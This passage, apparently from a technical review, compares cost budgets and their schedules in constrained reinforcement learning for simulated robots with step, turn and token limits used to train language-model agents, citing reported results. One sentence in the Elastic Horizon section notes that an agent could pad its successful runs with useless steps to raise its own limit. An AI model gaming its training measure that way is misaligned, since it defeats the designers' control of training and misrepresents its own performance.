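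Some of the gap in that last comparison could come from batch size. Each TRPO batch contained ten episodes and each SAC-LB batch only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. Batch size can't explain the difference between CPO and WCSAC, since CPO had the larger batches and still scored lower. All the results come from three random seeds.

Consecutive unsafe steps are worse than scattered ones for some kinds of harm but not others. A motor can cool between short overloads, so one long overload is worse. But if each unsafe step is a separate collision with a person, spreading the collisions out doesn't make them less harmful.

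### Starting with a strict budget

CPO and TRPO with a Lagrangian method generally had their longest unsafe stretches early in training. Starting with a smaller budget can reduce this early harm. Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with smaller budgets had smaller bursts of cost at the start, so their method, Simmer, starts with a small budget and raises it in stages to its final value. In one version, a controller raises the budget when recent costs are comfortably low and reduces it when they are too high. Another version learns when to move between stages.

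Experiments on Safety Gym compared a fixed schedule, which raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, with a constant limit of 25. Both used an improved Lagrangian method that also takes into account how quickly costs are changing. On the task where the Point robot has to reach goals, the cost rate was 0.0177 with the schedule and 0.0251 without it. Final rewards were similar, at 25.2 and 26.2. Across six tasks, the schedule cut the cost rate by 22 to 30 per cent.

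An agent that spent equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and exactly met each one, would have an average cost of 17.5 per episode, or 0.0175 per step. The measured rate is almost the same, so the schedule seems to reduce cost mainly by setting lower limits early in training, while the final policy can still reach the full limit of 25.

On a simulated pendulum with a cost limit on every episode, Simmer reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit, but an initial burst of violations remained. Starting with a smaller budget reduced this burst but did not remove it, because the agent still had to discover which actions were unsafe. Simmer's budget schedule also slowed learning, since the agent had to learn a new policy for each budget. When the limit on the same task applied to average cost instead, adding the remaining budget to the agent's observations almost eliminated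 violations without a schedule.

Simmer requires the task to be possible at every budget in the schedule. If the only route to a goal has a cost of 15, an agent with a budget of 10 can learn to stay safe but not to reach the goal.

### Starting with a loose budget

Other researchers start with a larger budget and tighten it. *Safety Modulation* (2025) does this because an untrained cost estimator may overestimate danger and discourage useful actions, and because an agent that settles into a safe area too soon may never find a better policy. With a final limit of 25 and a starting multiple of 2, the method lowers the limit linearly from 50 to 25 over a set number of training rounds. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) adds an extra allowance to CPO early in training and recalculates it for each state the agent visits, so some states can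 receive more than others.

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) shows when a loose budget helps and when it does harm. In its first example, an agent has to cross a cold river to reach a goal. The shortest crossing uses five squares of water, and the budget allows exactly that many. With the budget fixed at five, CPO and Lagrangian PPO both learned to stay at the start. When the budget began higher and fell gradually to five, both found the crossing.

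In the second example, the agent may enter only one square of water, but it can reach the goal by walking around the river. Agents that began with a loose budget learned to wade across and kept doing so after the budget tightened, while agents that had the strict budget from the start found the path around.

To prevent this, Shperberg and colleagues developed a version that adapts to the agent's progress. It waits until reward and cost have both stopped changing much, then lowers the limit if the agent is within it. If the agent is stuck above the limit, this version adds randomness to the agent's actions to help it find alternatives. It solved the second river problem.

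They then tested the schedules on the Car robot in Safety Gym's more crowded layouts, using five random seeds. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with the final limit in force for the last 5 per cent. Compared with training at the final limit throughout, a straight-line schedule raised reward by 20 to 600 per cent for PPO with a Lagrangian method and by 5 to 60 per cent for CPO. The adaptive schedule raised it by 40 to 900 per cent and 15 to 80 per cent respectively. The largest percentages probably reflect a low starting point, since Ray and colleagues had found that PPO with a Lagrangian method earned about an eighth of ordinary PPO's reward in the crowded layouts. The agents trained with the Lagrangian method met the final limit, while the CPO agents exceeded it with or without a schedule.

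All the schedules led to extra costs during training. A straight-line schedule from 75 to 25 allows an average cost of 50 per episode, or 500,000 over 10,000 episodes, compared with 250,000 at a constant limit of 25. The adaptive schedule had about the same extra cost as the straight-line one, and a schedule that tightened faster at first had the least.

With CPO, Shperberg and colleagues can also bound the total cost of training. They add up the limits over all episodes and allow for an error at each update of up to

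$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the policy can change and $\epsilon$ is the largest effect of that change on expected cost in any state. With $\delta=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the error is $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If costs are at most 1 per step, the highest possible discounted cost is 100, so the bound is useless once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. The error also grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, so the guarantee is weaker for longer tasks.

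Simmer starts with a strict limit and loosens it. This reduces harm during training, and suits tasks that the agent can already do on a small budget. The loose-budget methods instead tighten the limit over time, which helps the agent find behaviour that it would otherwise miss. They suit simulators, where extra violations do no damage. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) compromises by keeping the training budget as close as possible to the final one while making sure that the agent succeeds often enough to learn.

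How gradually a schedule changes can matter as much as its direction. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a simulated four-legged ant with a recovery mechanism, and varied a radius in that mechanism rather than a cost budget. When the radius changed gradually, the ant fell an average of 1,058 times during training and earned a reward of 2,938. When the radius changed in four sudden jumps, the ant fell 5,796 times and earned 1,601. When the radius stayed at its maximum, the ant fell 30,305 times and earned 305.

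### A robot hand with different cost limits

Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, varied the cost limit. They used CPO to train a simulated hand with 24 joints to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a cost of 0.01 whenever it strayed outside an imaginary cylinder between its starting point and the ball. They tried limits of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 per episode, which allow about 50, 25 and 10 violations if we ignore discounting.

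The hand needed more experience to learn the task at lower limits. A narrower cylinder also slowed learning. This agrees with the theory, in which less slack means more episodes, although the experiment did not measure slack.

CPO kept costs close to each limit for most of the training, unlike in Safety Gym. The researchers had first trained the hand to imitate 25 human demonstrations, so it did not have to find the ball by trial and error. A policy that already roughly works should need to try fewer unsafe actions.

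Another of their tests shows that the units of cost can affect learning. They multiplied the cost of each violation and the limit by the same factor, so the hand could make as many violations as before, but training took longer when the numbers were larger. Some differences in published results between limits may therefore come from how an algorithm handles large numbers, not from how strict the limit is.

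*RBGA* (2026) studied robot hands with a cost limit of 30 per episode. Its algorithm chooses actions based partly on the remaining budget. Without this feature, the agent took longer to meet the limit and earned no more reward. The algorithm also uses a guide policy for part of each episode, and reduces the guide's share to zero during training without changing the episode length.

### What the simulations leave out

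In Safety Gym, the danger zones are circles on the ground with no physical effect, so a robot that drives through one incurs a cost but is not damaged. A real robot that hits something may bend a wheel, and then it has to learn with a bent wheel or stop for repairs. A simulated agent can finish training despite 250,000 unsafe steps, but on real equipment the first serious accident could end the experiment.

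The simulator also reports every cost correctly and immediately. On a real robot, a sensor or a person has to detect the harm and may miss it. Safety Gym's standard cost is 1 for any unsafe step, so a light touch counts as much as a violent crash. At ten steps a second, a real robot would also need more than 11 days of continuous operation to complete 10 million steps.

None of these experiments appears to have varied episode length and budget independently. Ray et al. fixed both, while Jain et al. and Shperberg et al. changed only the budget. The benchmarks therefore don't show whether agents learn the same way with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps as with 12.5 over 500, although both allow the same cost per step.

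A simple test would train agents with each combination of episode length (500 or 1,000 steps) and cost limit (12.5 or 25), giving every agent the same total number of steps. Comparing a limit of 12.5 over 500 steps with one of 25 over 1,000 would show the effect of episode length at a constant cost rate. In Safety Gym, however, halving the episode length would also double the number of random layouts the agent sees. To separate the effect of episode length from that of layout variety, researchers would have to use each layout for two short episodes in a row.

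## Do the same trade-offs appear when language-model agents are trained?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length, so the episode's length depends partly on the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the reward usually comes only at the end and that researchers usually don't discount it. A discount factor of 0.999 would reduce the reward for a correct answer to about 37 per cent of its value after 1,000 tokens and 14 per cent after 2,000, which would push the model towards short answers.

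A language-model agent also uses tools such as a search engine or a web browser. Each turn typically consists of reasoning, a tool call and the result. The episode is the whole series of turns, and designers limit the number of turns, tokens or both. The agent usually receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so a run that hits the limit counts as a failure even if the agent was one click from the answer. Bootstrapping at the cut-off would require an estimate of future reward, and Yang and colleagues report that most current methods don't learn one.

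A cap on text can end an episode long before a cap on turns does. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a search agent whose results filled its context, the text a model can take in at once. Raising the context limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens increased the share of runs with a valid answer from 67 to 99.9 per cent. With the larger limit alone, the agent's reward still stayed flat during training. It rose steadily once the researchers removed all but the five latest tool results from the context.

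### Short and long limits on web tasks

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied step limits on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. Before any training, an agent using Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, completed about 24 per cent of 62 test tasks. Asking it to check its work before finishing made it take more steps and raised its success rate to at least 28 per cent. Using the same amount of computation for longer reasoning raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points. An extra step can reveal something new on a page, whereas extra reasoning uses only what the agent has already seen.

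The researchers then trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. They kept the successful runs and trained the model to imitate them. In tests, every agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need about six.

The agent with a limit of 5 steps learned fast, but its performance fell with further training. In tests, it often stopped too early, even with plenty of steps left. A short limit also produces fewer and shorter successful runs, so there is less to learn from. The agent with a limit of 20 steps learned slowly. A long successful run can contain many useless actions, and imitation reinforces them along with the useful ones. At first, this agent learned to associate going back or clicking random links with success. It eventually did better on sites that required exploration, such as a content management system, but the limit made little difference on simpler sites.

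In the corridor, a longer episode helped because it let the agent reach the goal. With language-model agents, a longer episode also makes it harder to tell which actions led to success. This agrees with the theory, in which longer episodes generally require more experience, although the theory's bounds don't describe this training method.

Shen and colleagues therefore increased the limit during training, from 10 steps to at most 30. One schedule added one step per round of training, while the other added 10 and so reached 30 in the third round. After ten rounds, the success rate was 32.3 per cent with the faster schedule and 29.5 per cent with the slower one. The gap amounts to less than two of the 62 test tasks, and the slower schedule had only reached about 20 steps by then, so the result doesn't show that a gradual increase is worse in itself.

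Larger experiments, with thousands of automatically generated training tasks, give stronger evidence for growing limits. WebVoyager, the second benchmark, mostly uses live websites.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager, 427 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10, rising to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

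On WebVoyager, training with a limit of 30 from the start made the agent perform worse than it did without training. With the growing limit, the agent's runs became shorter at first and then longer as the limit rose, and the agent went back and started new searches more often.

The growing limit did not help on every site. On a recipe site, the agent trained with it succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the agent with a fixed limit of 10. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, it succeeded only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the fixed-limit agent. When an action failed, it tended to return to a search engine and start again instead of using the site's own menus and filters. An agent that can reset itself may waste steps by restarting too often.

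### Growing limits in other agents

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also raised the limit in stages, so that the agent mastered simple tasks before it had room to explore. It tested the approach on web navigation, search, games, simulated physical tasks and science tasks. Open models improved by an average of 33.65 points, but this gain came from reinforcement learning as a whole, not just from raising the limit.

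In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used much longer episodes to train an agent that researches questions about images. They limited episodes to 25 turns for the first 5 updates, 50 for the next 10 and 75 for the last 10. Collecting the runs for one update took 15 minutes on average in the first stage and 25 minutes after that. Failed runs used more tool calls than successful ones throughout training, so a low limit early on mostly saves time on failures.

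The agent's average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five updates to 21.7 in the last five, still well below 75, so the higher limit probably mattered mainly for the hardest questions. On BrowseComp-V³, a set of difficult research questions, the agent scored 42.3 per cent in validation with up to 75 turns and 35.7 per cent in the final test with up to 50.

Tai and colleagues also trained an agent with a limit of 75 turns from the start. Early on, it did about as well as an agent limited to 25 turns, and then it got worse. They take this as support for raising the limit during training. But the 25-turn agent also got worse, and both agents kept receiving guidance from a stronger model, whereas in the main run that guidance ended after five updates. The prolonged guidance could therefore explain the decline.

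### Elastic Horizon

A schedule fixed in advance keeps raising the limit even if the agent no longer benefits. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) first measured where the benefit ends by training separate agents with fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns on two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as email and payments, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. On AppWorld, the score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from about 17 per cent with a limit of 10 turns to 60 per cent with a limit of 30, and then levelled off. On BFCL, the score levelled off at about 20 turns.

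Their method sets the limit from the lengths of the last 100 successful runs. It finds the 90th percentile, $P_{90}$, which is the length within which 90 per cent of those runs finished, and adds 10 turns to leave room for exploration. The limit $H$ then moves a tenth of the way towards this target:

$$H_{\text{new}}=0.9\,H+0.1\,(P_{90}+10).$$

A limit of 15 with a $P_{90}$ of 13 rises to 15.8, and a limit of 50 with a $P_{90}$ of 20 falls to 48. The limit stops changing when it is 10 turns above $P_{90}$. A limit that starts low can rise by at most one turn per update, because no successful run can be longer than the limit allowed.

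The table gives average success rates for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 throughout | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| 50 throughout | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Steady rise from 10 to 50, as in Xi and colleagues | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Larger jumps from 15 to 50, based on Shen and colleagues | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
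| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

Elastic Horizon did best in all four columns, by margins of 2 to 10 percentage points. The better fixed limit was 50 turns on AppWorld and 15 on BFCL, so using either benchmark's limit on the other would have reduced performance. The two BFCL experiments don't fully agree. In the first, performance stayed level up to 50 turns, but in the second, the smaller model trained unstably with that limit and did worse than with 15.

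Midway through training the larger model on AppWorld, Elastic Horizon used 25 per cent fewer tokens per update than ordinary fixed-limit training. At the end, it used 11 per cent fewer than the alternative that used the most.

The method needs successful runs to learn from, so it can't adjust the limit at first if the tasks are very hard. It also applies the same limit to easy and hard tasks. Because it measures how long successful runs are, not whether a longer limit would produce more of them, an agent that padded its successful runs with useless steps would raise its own limit.

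### A token budget with LACONIC

The Lagrangian method can also limit the length of written answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget of $B$ tokens for the average answer. An answer of length $L$ that earns a reward of $r$ then scores

$$r-\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{L-B}{B}\right).$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50% over budget and scores $1-0.5\times0.5=0.75$. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ after each batch according to the average answer length.

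The usual Lagrangian cost, $(L-B)/B$ without the maximum, would reward the model for shortening answers that already fit the budget. When the researchers tried this cost, the model's answers collapsed early in training into very short, useless ones. The researchers also cap $\lambda$ so that a correct answer that is too long always scores higher than a wrong one that fits.

Because the budget applies to the average, the model can write more on difficult problems.

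The researchers trained DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of maths problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Further training without a budget | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Budget of 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

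With a budget of 2,000, answers were less than half as long as the original model's and accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point. Halving the budget lowered accuracy by about 3 more points. Further training without a budget also shortened answers, by a third. This is probably because all training runs had a cap of about 4,000 tokens, so longer answers were cut off and received no reward. A maximum length can therefore work like a budget even if the designer doesn't intend it to.

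Average length stayed close to each budget during training but exceeded it by 23 to 64 per cent in the tests, which had a much higher cap and a different mix of problems. With the 2,000-token budget, the model averaged 3,976 tokens on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, and 1,556 on an easier set. An average budget holds only for the mix of tasks the agent trained on, so an operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it separately.

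Liu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the method's accuracy is within $B/L_{\max}$ of the best possible for the budget $B$, where $L_{\max}$ is the cap on length. With a budget of 2,000 and a cap of 4,000, this bound allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points, so the evidence that the loss is small comes from the experiments.

### Budgets that change from task to task

An operator may want to give an agent a larger budget for some tasks than for others. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* trains agents to work within different budgets on AppWorld and on a small grid task. The budget limits turns, tokens or calls to the apps, and the agent sees its total and remaining budget every turn, which is like giving a robot a clock or a collision counter.

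The information alone was not enough. With a budget of 36 turns, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters completed only 37 per cent of AppWorld tasks within the budget. The researchers then compared ten ways of including the budget in training. For each, they measured how far its success rate within the budget fell short of the best method's, averaged over the budgets they tested. Five of the results were:

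| Treatment of a training run that exceeds its budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| The run stops at the budget | 7.6 points |
| The run continues but earns 0 | 3.3 points |
| The run continues but earns −1 | 6.0 points |
| A penalty that rises if runs often overspend | 7.5 points |
| A similar penalty, plus one for the size of the overspend | 2.9 points |

Letting runs exceed the budget worked better than stopping them there. If a run stops at the budget, the agent never takes the later actions, so training can't discourage them. If the run continues and gets no reward, while another attempt at the same task succeeds within the budget, training makes every action in the over-budget run less likely. However, stopping uses less compute because the agent generates less text. For the simulated walking robots, by contrast, ending the episode at a fall helped.

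Agents generally stayed within the budget most reliably with a reward of −1, but they completed fewer tasks than with a reward of 0. The researchers suggest that the agents became hesitant near the limit. Very low rewards at the end of an episode similarly made the simulated robots too cautious. Each comparison used a single random seed, so the small gaps between the leading methods may be due to chance.

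The agents also adapted to a tight limit on turns by making more app calls in each turn. With a budget of 10 turns, those trained with three of the better methods made about 1.9 calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 turns. An agent trained without a budget-based reward made about one call per turn. The prompt had encouraged agents to combine calls, so this was not cheating. But if each call costs money, a limit on turns won't control spending.

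### Starting with a loose budget or a short limit

If a budget applies strictly to every answer, an untrained model may never earn a reward. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* analyses a simple example in which the agent makes $H$ choices between left and right, and only the path that goes left every time fits the budget. An agent that chooses at random needs $2^H$ attempts on average to find it. A curriculum can start with a budget that half of all paths fit, so the agent learns to go left at the first choice, and then tighten the budget one choice at a time. With this curriculum, the number of attempts grows as $H^3$. By the paper's formula, with 95 per cent confidence, 20 choices take about 12,400 attempts instead of about a million.

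The practical version of the curriculum chooses the tightest limit, no lower than the final one, at which at least half of the model's recent attempts would have succeeded. The researchers tested it on simple arithmetic problems with a small maths model whose answers averaged about 140 tokens before training. Under the final limit, the trained model wrote only about three tokens, little more than the answer itself. It answered correctly within the limit 74 per cent of the time with the curriculum, compared with 61 per cent when the final limit applied from the start. A model trained without a limit was right 91 per cent of the time, but none of its answers fitted within the final limit. The limit therefore reduced accuracy substantially, even with the curriculum.

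This curriculum tightens its limit during training, whereas the web agents did better when their limit increased. Both approaches keep the agent succeeding often enough to learn. The web agents could already complete some tasks in a few steps, so a short limit still gave them successes to imitate, with fewer useless actions. The maths model initially had no successes within its final limit, so it had to start with a looser one.

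### Expense and harm

The budget for language-model agents usually limits episode length, measured in turns or tokens. The budget and the episode limit are then almost the same, so these experiments can't show how a separate limit on harm would interact with episode length. The budgets on app calls come closest to a separate limit, because the number of calls can vary while the number of turns stays fixed.

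Staying within a token budget is also much easier than avoiding collisions. A program can count tokens exactly and stop the model at any point. The model can also always stop early, so it has a known safe policy from the start, one that leaves nearly the whole budget unused. OptPess-LP needs this prior knowledge, which a robot usually lacks. Researchers could prevent language models from exceeding the budget during training, but they allow it because it uses only extra computing time and can improve learning.

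That tolerance would be risky if the agent's actions had lasting effects. AppWorld's payments are simulated, so sending money to the wrong person does no harm. Damage in software can also be undone between episodes, as when Xi and colleagues restored every WebArena server to its original state after each episode. On a real payment service, an agent limited to 10 turns could still make a wrong payment on the first. The designer would have to assign a separate cost to harmful actions, and the agent would have to learn which actions those are without trying too many of them.
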